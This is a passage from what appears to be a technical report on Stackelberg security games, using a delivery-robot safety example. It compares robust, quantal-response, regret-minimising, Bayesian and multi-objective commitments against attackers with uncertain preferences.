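If the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender should always protect A, and it loses 10 when the attacker hits A and B. If the attacker can see it, the defender should divide its protection equally between A and B. The attacker then hits A and C, and the defender loses only 2.

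If the defender divides its protection but the attacker isn't watching and hits A and B anyway, the loss is 10.5. Committing therefore raises the loss by 0.5 if the attacker doesn't see it and lowers the loss by 8 if the attacker does, so it is worthwhile if the chance of being seen is above about 6%. In other games this threshold may be higher. Korzhyk and colleagues propose modelling the chance explicitly, and show that a best commitment that is also a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium strategy whatever the chance is. When it isn't a Nash strategy, the right coverage may be neither the best commitment nor a Nash strategy, and they leave efficient ways of finding it to future work.

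### When ties go the wrong way

Equal coverage gives the company a payoff of 1 only if the attacker, who is indifferent, chooses the yard. If the attacker chooses distance instead, the company gets 1/3. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls a commitment like this unstable because the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The courier game had the same problem at an inspection rate of exactly 10%, where the courier is indifferent.

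Bulinski and colleagues prove that this is normal. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single best commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. (A pure commitment always uses the same action.)

As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff is a linear function of its mixture, so the best mixture lies at a corner of the region where that response is best for the follower. Unless that corner is a pure strategy, it lies on the border with another region, and there the follower is indifferent between two responses. The leader's payoffs from those two responses would be equal only by coincidence, except in zero-sum games, where the leader is indifferent whenever the follower is.

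The potential loss is also usually not tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the chance that the best commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most $g$ between the good and bad responses is at most proportional to $g/W$.

The leader can still break the tie by shifting its mixture slightly, but Bulinski and colleagues point out that staying very close to the tie leaves the leader vulnerable to small mistakes by the follower.

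#### Does this apply to security games?

A theorem that holds for almost all payoff tables could still fail for every security game, because security games make up a negligible share of all possible tables. With three targets and one check, a full table has nine entries for each player, but a security game uses only six numbers for each, two per target.

The same reasoning works directly for the simplest security games, in which a single check can cover any one target. Korzhyk and colleagues show that, apart from special cases, the best coverage in these games depends only on the attacker's payoffs. We can therefore hold the attacker's payoffs fixed and draw the defender's at random. If the best coverage is mixed, the attacker is indifferent between at least two covered targets, and only by coincidence would the defender also be indifferent about which of them is attacked. The best coverage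 is always mixed if the attacker prefers any unprotected target to any protected one, because if the defender always checked one target, the attacker would choose another. So in this class of games, the best commitment is almost always unstable.

A defender whose checks can cover any single target can remove the tie by moving a little coverage away from the target it wants attacked, as in the adjusted row of the table. Bulinski and colleagues caution that this may be impossible when the defender faces further restrictions on how it can use its resources.

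### When the attacker sees only a sample

An attacker who watches a robot for a month sees a finite number of checks but not the probabilities that produced them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees $N$ independent draws from the leader's mixed strategy and responds as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities.

In one of their games, the leader chooses the probability $p$ of its first action. Its payoff is $p$ if the follower thinks that $p$ is at most ½, and $-p$ otherwise. With perfect observation, the best commitment is $p=½$, for a payoff of ½. But if the follower sees an odd number of draws, the observed frequency is above ½ exactly half the time, so the expected payoff is zero. More observations make the errors smaller but don't solve this, because the commitment lies right on the border, where even a tiny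 error can change the response.

The company has the same problem with equal coverage. An attacker who counts checks will attack whichever constraint the company happened to check least, which is about equally likely to be any of them. So the company's expected payoff is about 0.67 instead of 1, no matter how long the attacker watches.

For games where the leader has two actions, Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the loss persists for any mixed commitment at which the leader's payoff jumps, and they describe how the argument extends to games with more actions. Pure commitments are safe because every observation shows the same action. In zero-sum games, a follower's mistake can only help the leader. In one of their examples, the leader's payoff rises from ½ to ¾ if the follower sees only one draw.

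Muthukumar and Sahai move the commitment away from the border, by a smaller distance as the number of observations grows. With the adjusted coverage of 35%, 35% and 30%, the company can expect a payoff of about 0.75 if the attacker watches 100 trips and 0.88 if it watches 1,000. If the company expects the attacker to watch longer, it can use a smaller adjustment and get closer to 1. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the leader's payoff approaches the ideal in this way, provided that the follower has enough observations for the number of actions the leader can mix. They also prove that no other commitment can beat the ideal payoff by more than an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the leader can gain little by trying to confuse a well-informed attacker.

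The tests used random security games with five targets and one check. Players' payoffs were between 0 and 1 for a success and between −1 and 0 for a failure. The best commitment did poorly on average, and the adjusted ones did much better, even with very many observations. With $N$ observations, the adjusted commitments' shortfall from the ideal payoff shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many observations halved it. The attacker in these games always prefers an unprotected target to a protected one, so the games belong to the class where the best commitment is almost always unstable.

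### When the attacker's response is only nearly the best

An attacker might see the coverage perfectly and still choose an attack slightly worse than its best response. For example, Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack fell short of its aim in some tasks because it relied on imperfect estimates.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, assume that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best available, and that it chooses the one that is worst for the leader. If $x$ is the leader's mixture, $j$ is the follower's action, and $u_L$ and $u_F$ are their payoffs, the leader solves

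$$\max_x\;\min_{j\in B_\delta(x)} u_L(x,j),\qquad B_\delta(x)=\Big\{j:\;u_F(x,j)>\max_{k}u_F(x,k)-\delta\Big\}.$$

The leader doesn't need to know why the follower deviates. The follower may have misjudged the probabilities, made a planning mistake, or had slightly different payoffs from the ones the leader assumed. The inequality is strict because, as Gan and colleagues show, some games would have no solution if the set also included actions exactly $\delta$ below the best.

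With $\delta=0.05$, the solution to the robot example is the adjusted coverage of 35%, 35% and 30%. The attacker can expect 0.70 from the yard and 0.65 from each of the other targets, and this gap of 0.05 is just enough to rule the others out. The company gets 0.90, which is 0.10 less than it would get without this protection.

How much robustness costs in general depends on the inducibility gap, $\Delta$, which measures how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer any given action. The company can make the attacker prefer the yard by ½ by never checking it and checking each of the others half the time. It can do the same for any other constraint, so $\Delta=½$. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues prove that for any $\delta$ below $\Delta$,

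$$u_{\text{robust}}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\Big)\,u_{\text{best}},$$

where $u_{\text{best}}$ is the payoff from the best commitment against a perfect follower with favourable ties. The proof mixes the two strategies. The company uses equal coverage with probability 0.9 and the coverage that favours the yard (½, ½, 0) with probability 0.1, which gives exactly 35%, 35% and 30%.

The guarantee weakens as the number of constraints grows. With ten equally valuable constraints and one check, the company can make the attacker prefer a given constraint by a margin of at most 1/9. Allowing for the same $\delta$ of 0.05 could then reduce the payoff by up to 45%.

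The robust commitment is hard to compute, but replacing it with a simpler one can lower the defender's payoff. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the best commitment and the worst-case commitment fall at least ¼ short of the robust payoff. Each extra follower action can double the number of linear programs their exact method must solve, and they prove that even finding a close approximation is NP-hard. They do give an approximation method that is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial.

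The defender must also choose $\delta$. If the attacker were willing to accept 0.06 less than its best payoff, it could choose distance, which would reduce the company's payoff from 0.90 to 0.35.

### Human attackers

People deviate from best responses in ways that psychologists have studied. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, built two of these into a method called COBRA. It assumes that the attacker may choose any response close to the best, much as in the robust equilibrium. It also assumes an anchoring bias, meaning that people start by thinking all possibilities are equally likely and are slow to change their minds. If the defender has $n$ possible actions and takes action $i$ with probability $x_i$, the attacker perceives

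$$x_i'=\frac{\alpha}{n}+(1-\alpha)\,x_i .$$

An attacker with $\alpha=0.5$ would see coverage of 35%, 35% and 30% as roughly 34%, 34% and 32%. The margin meant to steer it to the yard would look half as large, so the company would need to double the actual margin to compensate.

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA with 218 people who played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport, and each player chose a door to rob. Players could see more of the pirates' strategy in some versions of the game than in others. The version of COBRA with both assumptions earned significantly more than the standard best commitment. In some cases, even simple baselines, such as guarding every door equally or using the worst-case commitment, did better than the standard best commitment.

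COBRA protects against any response within its margin but not against one just outside it. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced this cut-off with a method called MATCH, which limits the defender's loss when the attacker deviates from its best response to at most $\beta$ times the attacker's own loss. With $\beta=1$, an attacker who gives up 0.1 can reduce the defender's payoff by at most 0.1. A very large $\beta$ gives the best commitment, and $\beta=0$ gives the same guarantee as the worst-case commitment.

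For the robot, $\beta=1$ gives coverage of 6/13, 4/13 and 3/13, or about 46%, 31% and 23%. The company gets 0.69 if the attacker chooses the yard, its best option. The attacker and the company each get 0.08 less if the attacker chooses speed instead, and 0.23 less if it chooses distance.

In a short abstract, Pita and colleagues describe a study comparing MATCH with five other methods, in which 253 people played 5,956 games with perfect, limited or no observation of the defender's strategy. The abstract gives no outcome figures. A longer paper from the same year, also called *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, reports results from 363 people who played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. It compares MATCH with a method that modelled the attacker's mistakes statistically, using a parameter estimated in earlier research. MATCH did as well or better in over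 90% of the 104 settings, although its parameter $\beta$ was set to 1 and never tuned.

That count includes settings where the two methods performed about equally. The players were online volunteers who saw the exact coverage and all the payoffs and played for small bonuses, so they may not resemble someone planning a real attack. In later experiments, a richer model of how people choose could beat MATCH, so a statistical model may still be worth using when there is good data on the attackers.

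### Quantal response as insurance

The usual statistical model is quantal response, in which better options are more likely but not certain. If the attacker expects a payoff of $U_j$ from target $j$, it chooses that target with probability

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}} .$$

At $\lambda=0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a perfect best response. At any $\lambda$, it divides its attacks equally between targets that offer it exactly the same expected payoff. Equal coverage makes the targets tie in this way, so it always earns the company 0.67. If $\lambda=50$, changing the coverage slightly, to roughly 36%, 34% and 30%, raises the company's payoff to about 0.85.

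In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) argue that planning for a quantal attacker helps protect the defender even if the defender has the wrong $\lambda$ or the attacker isn't quantal at all. They tested this on simulated computer networks with real software vulnerabilities, where the defender places a decoy on one machine and the attacker chooses a machine to attack.

In Rahman and colleagues' main game, with 16 machines, the best commitment leaves the attacker indifferent between five of them. In theory it gives the defender −76.92, but against quantal attackers it gives between −77.41 and −77.45. They then tried every combination of six assumed and six true values of $\lambda$, and the quantal commitment did better in all 36, by 0.03 to 0.49. It also did better in all 108 comparisons in three other games. In one of these, which used an older system for scoring vulnerabilities,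 nine machines were tied, and the best commitment gave about −80 instead of the predicted −63.

All of these attackers were quantal, which favours a method designed for them. A separate test ran the same quantal commitment, for $\lambda=2$, against 18 attackers, several of which followed other rules. It beat the best commitment against 12 of them, by up to 1.08 when the attacker resolved near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. It was about level against two and did worse against the other four, by 0.12 to 0.24. Those four mostly or always attacked the one target that the best commitment was designed for. The extra losses are small compared with a total loss of about 77, but the benefits in this game are small too.

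Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% when they varied the game's parameters. These are hard to reconcile with the main game, where the largest gain was under 1%. Percentage gains depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale, so the absolute differences are a better guide. The researchers compared the quantal commitment with the unadjusted best commitment, random placement and a simple greedy rule, but not with MATCH or a robust equilibrium. The results therefore show that dealing with ties is worthwhile, but not that quantal response is the best way to do it.

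They also found that a moderately random attacker does the most damage. In a network of eight machines, the defender's best payoff was −47.3 against a nearly random attacker ($\lambda=0.1$), −51.2 against a moderately random one ($\lambda=0.5$), and close to −48.9 against a nearly perfect one. The nearly random attacker wastes many of its attacks, and the defender can steer the nearly perfect one more easily.

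### What each commitment costs

The table below compares the commitments in the robot example. The first row of payoffs shows how much each one loses, compared with 1.00 for the best commitment, when the attacker behaves exactly as predicted. These losses would differ in other games. The table assumes that an attacker who can't see the coverage attacks at the Nash equilibrium frequencies.

| | Best commitment | Robust ($\delta=0.05$) | Quantal ($\lambda=50$) | MATCH ($\beta=1$) | Worst-case |
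|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (%) | 33, 33, 33 | 35, 35, 30 | 36, 34, 30 | 46, 31, 23 | 55, 27, 18 |
| Best response, favourable ties | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Best response, unfavourable ties | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Most harmful choice less than 0.05 below its best | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Quantal response, $\lambda=50$ | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
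| Watches 100 trips | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Cannot see the coverage | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Most harmful choice of all | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Difficulty of computing it in general | Easy (linear programs) | NP-hard | Repeated searches, which may miss the best answer | Mixed-integer program, fast in tests | Easy (one linear program) |

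## How should a defender plan when it does not know what the attacker wants?

Every commitment in the last section except the worst-case one requires at least a rough idea of the attacker's preferences. A defender often doesn't even know whether it faces a constraint attacker or a goal attacker, and protecting against one can help the other attacker.

Suppose a delivery company puts a share $x$, between 0 and 1, of its effort into protecting its robots' safety constraint. More protection makes the robots more cautious, which a goal attacker exploits. A constraint attacker causes a loss of $10-6x$, and a goal attacker causes a loss of $2x$.

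The worst-case rule minimises the larger of the two losses. The loss from the constraint attacker is always larger, since even at $x=1$ it is 4, while the loss from the goal attacker is 2. A defender following the rule therefore chooses $x=1$, and the goal attacker does not affect the choice.

Minimax regret compares each loss with what the company would have lost if it had known which attacker it faced. If it knew it faced a constraint attacker, it would choose $x=1$ and lose 4, so its regret is $(10-6x)-4=6-6x$. If it knew it faced a goal attacker, it would choose $x=0$ and lose nothing, so its regret is $2x$. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at $x=3/4$, where both are 1.5.

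A Bayesian defender assigns a probability $p$ to the constraint attacker and minimises the expected loss,

$$p(10-6x)+(1-p)\,2x \;=\; 10p+(2-8p)\,x .$$

The expected loss falls as $x$ increases if $p$ is above 1/4, and rises if $p$ is below 1/4. The best choice therefore jumps from no protection to full protection as $p$ passes 1/4. At exactly 1/4, every choice has an expected loss of 2.5.

The company could also set a hard limit on the loss a constraint attacker can cause. If the limit is 5.5, $x$ must be at least 3/4. Raising $x$ further would only increase the loss a goal attacker can cause, so the company picks $x=3/4$ without using a probability.

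| Rule | $x$ | Loss to a constraint attacker | Loss to a goal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, $p$ below 1/4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 3/4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Limit of 5.5 on the first loss | 3/4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian, $p$ above 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The limit and the regret rule lead to the same choice here only because the limit is 5.5. With a limit of 7, the company would choose $x=1/2$.

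### Planning with a prior

In this example the company knows the loss from each attacker in advance. In a real game, each attacker also responds to what the defender does. A Bayesian Stackelberg game includes this by giving the follower one of several types, $\theta$, each with its own payoffs. The follower knows its type, and the leader knows only a prior $\mu$, the probability of each type. As *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) sets out, the leader chooses the mixed strategy

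$$x^*=\arg\max_x \sum_{\theta}\mu(\theta)\,U^{\theta}\big(x,\,j^{\theta}(x)\big),$$

where $j^{\theta}(x)$ is the best response of type $\theta$, and $U^\theta$ is the leader's payoff against that type.

Finding this strategy is NP-hard, although it is easy when the attacker has one known type. Changing the coverage to steer one type towards a harmless target may push another type towards a harmful one. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, build games in which certain pairs of types conflict, so that the leader can't get both to act as it wants. Finding the best commitment then requires finding the largest group of types with no conflicts, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

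They also show that a fast method can guarantee only a small share of the best possible payoff when there are many types. If no payoff is negative, a leader facing $\tau$ types can pick one at random and plan for it alone. It guesses correctly with probability $1/\tau$, so on average it gets at least $1/\tau$ of the best possible payoff. With ten types that is 10%, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee substantially more in every game unless P = NP.

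Security games have more structure than general games, but *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that finding the best commitment is NP-hard even in simple security games where each resource can protect any one target. It is still unknown whether a Nash equilibrium of these games can always be found in polynomial time. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they can't prove that it always is.

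#### How DOBSS works

The older exact method merges all the types into one composite attacker, and each of this attacker's actions specifies what every type would do. With three constraints and ten types, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ such actions, and the method solves a separate linear program for each.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid building this table. Their method, DOBSS, relies on the fact that the types act independently, so the leader can evaluate a strategy against each type separately and add up the results. For each type $l$ and action $j$, DOBSS has a variable $q^l_j$ that equals 1 if that type chooses that action and 0 otherwise. Three constraints and ten types need only 30 of these. If $p^l$ is the probability of type $l$, and $R^l_{ij}$ and $C^l_{ij}$ are the leader's and follower's payoffs when the leader takes action $i$, the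 problem is

$$\max_{x,q,a}\;\sum_{l}p^l\sum_{i,j}R^l_{ij}\,x_i\,q^l_j
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
0\;\le\; a^l-\sum_i C^l_{ij}x_i\;\le\;(1-q^l_j)\,M .$$

The probabilities $x_i$ must also add up to 1, and each type must choose exactly one action. The left inequality makes $a^l$ at least as large as the type's payoff from every action. For the action the type chooses, $1-q^l_j$ is zero, so the right inequality forces $a^l$ to equal the payoff from that action, which must therefore be a best response. For all other actions, the large constant $M$ makes the right inequality irrelevant.

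The objective multiplies two unknowns, $x_i$ and $q^l_j$, which makes the problem hard for standard software to solve. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, $z^l_{ij}$, and add constraints that keep the new variables consistent with the old ones. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

DOBSS can still take exponential time because in the worst case the solver must try every combination of responses, but in practice it can usually rule out most combinations early. Paruchuri and colleagues tested it on random games in which a robot patrols houses and the robber may be any of up to 14 types. With two houses and 14 types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved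 games with all 14 in under 400 seconds. The ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport also used DOBSS.

*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the model to an electricity network whose defender knows neither the attacker's capabilities nor its intent. The defender starts with a prior over attacker profiles and revises it as it detects attacks.

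### Giving a range instead of a probability

A defender may have no basis for a prior but still know roughly what each target is worth to an attacker. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) gives each of the attacker's payoffs a lower and upper bound, and maximises the defender's worst-case payoff within those bounds.

For any coverage, the defender finds the payoff $R$ that the attacker can be sure of by taking the attacker's lowest possible expected payoff for each target and then the highest of these. A target can be the attacker's best choice only if its highest possible payoff to the attacker is at least $R$. The defender can ignore the other targets, and is guaranteed at least its own worst payoff among those that remain.

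We can apply this to the robot with three constraints. The attacker gains 6 from a distance violation, 3 from a speed violation and 2 from a yard violation, and the company loses 10, 2 and 5 respectively. The company can make one check per trip.

| What the company knows about the attacker's gains | Coverage (distance, speed, yard) | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 67%, 33%, 0% | 1.33 |
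| Within 0.5 | 68%, 16%, 16% | 1.68 |
| Within 1 | 67%, 0%, 33% | 3.33 |
| Nothing | 67%, 0%, 33% | 3.33 |

(In the first two rows, the company must move a tiny amount of coverage away from speed to avoid a tie.) With exact knowledge, the company can steer the attacker to speed, as before. If each gain may be off by up to 0.5, it can still do this by moving some coverage from speed to the yard, so that the attacker always expects more from speed than from the alternatives. If the gains may be off by up to 1, the company would need more than one check per trip to rule out both of the other constraints, so its best guarantee is the same as if it knew nothing about the attacker. Information about an attacker's aims is therefore useful only if it is precise enough to rule something out.

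Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm guesses a guaranteed payoff, checks whether the defender has enough resources to achieve it, and then raises or lowers the guess. With $n$ targets and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, its running time grows as $n^2\log(1/\epsilon)$. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a mixed-integer program needed for 300.

This speed depends on letting each payoff vary separately. Letchford and colleagues show that planning for the worst case is computationally hard when the defender faces an arbitrary list of attacker types. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even distinguish games in which the defender can guarantee a payoff of 1 from those in which it can guarantee only 0. So dropping the prior doesn't by itself make planning easier. It helps in Kiekintveld and colleagues' model because the worst case for each target doesn't depend in any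 complicated way on the attacker's payoffs from the other targets.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also used intervals as a shortcut when a prior was available, replacing each probability distribution with a range around its mean. This method did better than the best existing Bayesian approximation when payoffs followed uniform distributions, and slightly worse when they followed bell curves. The comparisons favour the interval method somewhat, because the researchers chose the best interval width for each setting. A defender that treated the mean payoffs as exact did poorly in every case, which suggests that ignoring the uncertainty is worse than modelling it crudely.

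When an agent acts over many steps, the attacker responds with a whole plan, and there may be no single plan that is best for the attacker under every payoff in the range. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, therefore fix the worst-case payoffs first and then let the attacker respond to them. If several actions could each be the attacker's best, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the defender. Their mixed-integer program grows with the size of the game in the same way as the program for known payoffs.

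### Minimising regret

Worst-case planning can put effort where it achieves very little. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets and one guard. The defender knows only that the attacker's reward for hitting an unprotected target is between 0 and 10, and that its penalty for hitting a protected one is between 0 and 4. The first two columns of the table show the defender's payoffs, and the last two show the defender's expected payoff from an attack on each target under two commitments.

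| Target | If protected | If unprotected | Worst-case commitment (1, 0, 0) | Minimax regret (0.34, 0.44, 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −6.66 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | −6 | −1.16 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 | −3.24 |

The worst-case commitment always guards target 1, although this improves the outcome there by only 1. If the attacker would hit target 2 even if it were guarded, the defender gets −6 when guarding target 2 would have given it 5, a regret of 11. The regret-minimising commitment spreads the guard over all three targets, which limits the largest regret to 6.2. Compared with the worst-case commitment, its guaranteed payoff is only 0.66 lower, and its payoff from an attack on target 2 is almost 5 higher.

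In general, let $v(x,\theta)$ be the defender's payoff from commitment $x$ when the attacker has payoffs $\theta$. The defender solves

$$\min_x\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{x'}v(x',\theta)-v(x,\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the best the defender could have done had it known $\theta$. It makes the problem hard because both the attacker's payoffs and the ideal commitment $x'$ vary continuously. Nguyen and colleagues start with a sample of possible cases, find the commitment with the least regret over the sample, add the case in which that commitment has the most regret, and repeat. With 50 targets this took about ten minutes, so regret is much harder to minimise than the worst-case loss in Kiekintveld and colleagues' model.

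The defender can also use a large regret to identify where more information would help. Nguyen and colleagues use regret to choose which payoffs to ask an expert about. In games with 20 targets, one of their methods reduced regret much faster than asking at random.

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) makes a similar case for minimising regret when a defender is choosing between encryption schemes without knowing the attacker's budget. Planning for the largest budget is very conservative, whereas minimising regret keeps the choice close to the best one for each plausible budget.

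One weakness of regret is that it can depend on options the defender would never use. Suppose the delivery company could also ground its robots at the first sign of trouble, losing 3 to a constraint attacker and 9 to a goal attacker. The best result against a constraint attacker is now 3 instead of 4, so the regret from choosing $x$ rises to $7-6x$, which equals $2x$ at $x=7/8$. This option raises the company's protection from 3/4 to 7/8, but it is hard to see why it should, since the company still wouldn't ground its robots.

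### Keeping the losses separate

All the rules so far compare the two losses on one scale. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Security Games* (Brown, An and colleagues, 2012) argues that this is sometimes wrong. Its example is the Los Angeles metro, where the Sheriff's Department must deal with ticketless travellers, ordinary criminals and terrorists.

Brown, An and colleagues explain in *An Extended Study on Multi-Objective Security Games* that each group attacks the system in its own way. Fare evaders may prefer busy stations, where an inspector is less likely to reach them. Criminals may prefer quiet stations, and terrorists may choose places of economic or cultural importance. The harms are also measured in different units. Fare evasion cost the system more than $5 million a year, and passengers and staff suffered 1,216 serious crimes in 2010, a category that runs from petty theft to homicide.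 Figures on terrorist threats were not public. Patrols that check tickets may also deter some crime, so the aims don't always conflict, but the department could not protect 70 stations against all three groups at once.

For the metro, Brown and colleagues keep a separate payoff $U_i$ for each attacker type $i$ and look for coverages that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other coverage does better against one type without doing worse against another. The payoffs from all such coverages form the Pareto frontier. The department had told them it would rather choose from a set of alternatives than receive a single answer. A Bayesian model would need the probability of each type and a common unit for lost fares and lost lives, and it would recommend a single schedule without showing what the department gave up to get it.

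In the two-attacker example, every $x$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, since more protection always helps against one attacker and hurts against the other. Along the frontier, each extra unit of loss the company accepts from a goal attacker reduces its loss from a constraint attacker by 3 units. The company still has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

#### The same form as a constrained decision process

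To find points on the frontier, Brown and colleagues maximise one payoff and set a floor under each of the others:

$$\max_c\;U_1(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_i(c)\ge b_i\;\;\text{for } i=2,\dots,n .$$

This has the same form as a constrained decision process. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) writes that problem as maximising one value, $V_0(\pi)$, subject to $V_i(\pi)\ge c_i$ for each of the others. If $V_0$ is the reward, $V_1$ is minus the cost and $c_1 = -\kappa$, this is the problem from the start of the report. The cost limit corresponds to the floor on the payoff against a second attacker.

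Brown and colleagues illustrate the search with two attacker types. With no minimum on $U_2$, the best coverage gives payoffs of (100, 10). They then require $U_2$ to be at least 15, the 10 just found plus a step of 5, which gives (80, 25). Requiring at least 30 gives (60, 60), and further steps give (30, 70) and (10, 75). No coverage can raise $U_2$ to 80, so the search stops. A smaller step finds more of the frontier, and any point the search misses exceeds the nearest found point by at most the step size in each payoff.

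A Bayesian defender would not choose (80, 25) under any prior. It would prefer this point to (100, 10) only if it gave the first type a weight below 43%, and to (60, 60) only if that weight were above 64%. But a defender that needs at least 80 against the first type and as much as possible against the second should choose (80, 25). Maximizing a weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier that do not bulge outwards. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) notes that setting floors does not have this limitation.

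Frontiers with dents like this are less of a problem in an ordinary constrained decision process, where an agent can fill in any dent by choosing randomly between two policies with the right probabilities. A defender can't do this if the attacker is watching, because the attacker responds to the mixture as a whole and may choose a target it would not have chosen against either coverage alone. So although the two problems have the same form, methods that rely on averaging may not carry over from one to the other.

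The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ from earlier sections, which *SHAPO* (2026) describes as a common way to enforce a cost limit, also has a counterpart here. For the delivery company with a limit of 5.5, the penalised loss is $2x+\lambda(10-6x-5.5)$, and the limit just holds at $\lambda=1/3$. This weighs the two attackers in the ratio 1 to 3, as a Bayesian defender with $p=1/4$ would, but the weights come from the limit rather than from beliefs about attackers. At $\lambda=1/3$ every $x$ gives the same penalised loss, so the company still needs the limit itself to choose $x=3/4$.

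Bounding all objectives but one is also common outside security. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) uses this method to plan for several agents with competing objectives, because it doesn't require ranking the agents in advance.

The computation needed to map the frontier grows quickly with the number of attacker types. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Multi-Objective Security Games Provably via Space Discretization Based Evolutionary Search*, report that earlier methods could handle at most 8 types and 25 targets together. Their own method reached 20 types and 100 targets by searching over which targets each type would find most attractive, instead of over the coverage probabilities. A person would still struggle to choose from a frontier with 20 dimensions. The approach does not require probabilities or a common unit, but the defender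 needs a list of attacker types and must know what each one wants.

### Is a prior worth using?

If constraint attackers are rare, a defender that plans for the worst case loses much more than it needs to. Suppose only 1% of the delivery company's attackers target the constraint. Full protection, the worst-case plan, then has an expected loss of 2.02 per attack, about 20 times the 0.1 expected with no protection. Almost all of the loss under full protection comes from goal attackers exploiting unnecessary caution.

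A prior can also rest on good evidence. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* notes that a leader may learn the prior by observing a population of followers. For example, a metro operator can estimate how many passengers travel without a ticket by checking a random sample. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies how defenders can revise their estimates as they see more attacks, though this may give the attacker a reason to mislead them.

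For rare attacks there may be no such evidence. Nguyen and colleagues say that in counter-terrorism, assessing a prior can be nearly as difficult as assessing the attacker's payoffs. In the example, if the company believes that 20% of attackers target the constraint, it chooses no protection and expects to lose 2 per attack, compared with 2.4 under full protection. This saves 0.4 on average, but one attack in five now causes a loss of 10 instead of 4. If the true share is 40%, the average loss is 4 without protection and 2.8 with full protection, so a moderate error in the prior is enough to change which of the two is better.

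A Bayesian could reply that the problem is the losses rather than the prior, and that a company that considers a collision catastrophic should assign it a larger loss. With a loss of $100-60x$ from the constraint attacker, full protection becomes worthwhile once $p$ passes about 3%. This is a good reply if the company can defend the figure of 100. But the decision then depends on multiplying a very uncertain probability by a very uncertain loss, and the company may find it easier to say what level of harm it will not accept. Brown and colleagues' objection to comparing lives with ticket revenue also applies equally to the larger figure.

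One compromise is *distributionally robust* planning, which protects against errors in the prior by considering a set of plausible priors. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) lists it among the current approaches to uncertainty about a follower's payoffs. If the company thinks $p$ is between 5% and 30%, the highest value gives the largest expected loss whatever $x$ is, so the company plans for 30% and chooses full protection. If the range is 5% to 20%, it chooses no protection. This method handles vague beliefs sensibly, but the choice still jumps from no protection to full protection at 1/4, and it now depends entirely on the top of the range.

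Another compromise is to use the prior but limit the harm if it is wrong. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies players who want the best expected result against a known distribution of opponents and also low regret against any opponent, including ones the distribution leaves out. Its players meet the same opponent repeatedly, but the idea also works for a single decision. If the company requires its regret to be at most 2 against either attacker, it must choose $x$ between 2/3 and 1. When $p$ is low, the company then chooses 2/3 instead of 0, which reduces its largest possible loss from 10 to 6.

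Using a prior is therefore justified when attacks are frequent enough to count and the losses are measured in the same unit, as with fare evasion. It is much harder to justify for rare catastrophic violations, because they have the least data and a small change in the prior can remove the protection.

### When a limit makes the prior unnecessary

A cost limit can protect against every listed type without a prior if it applies to each type separately. The defender's problem is then

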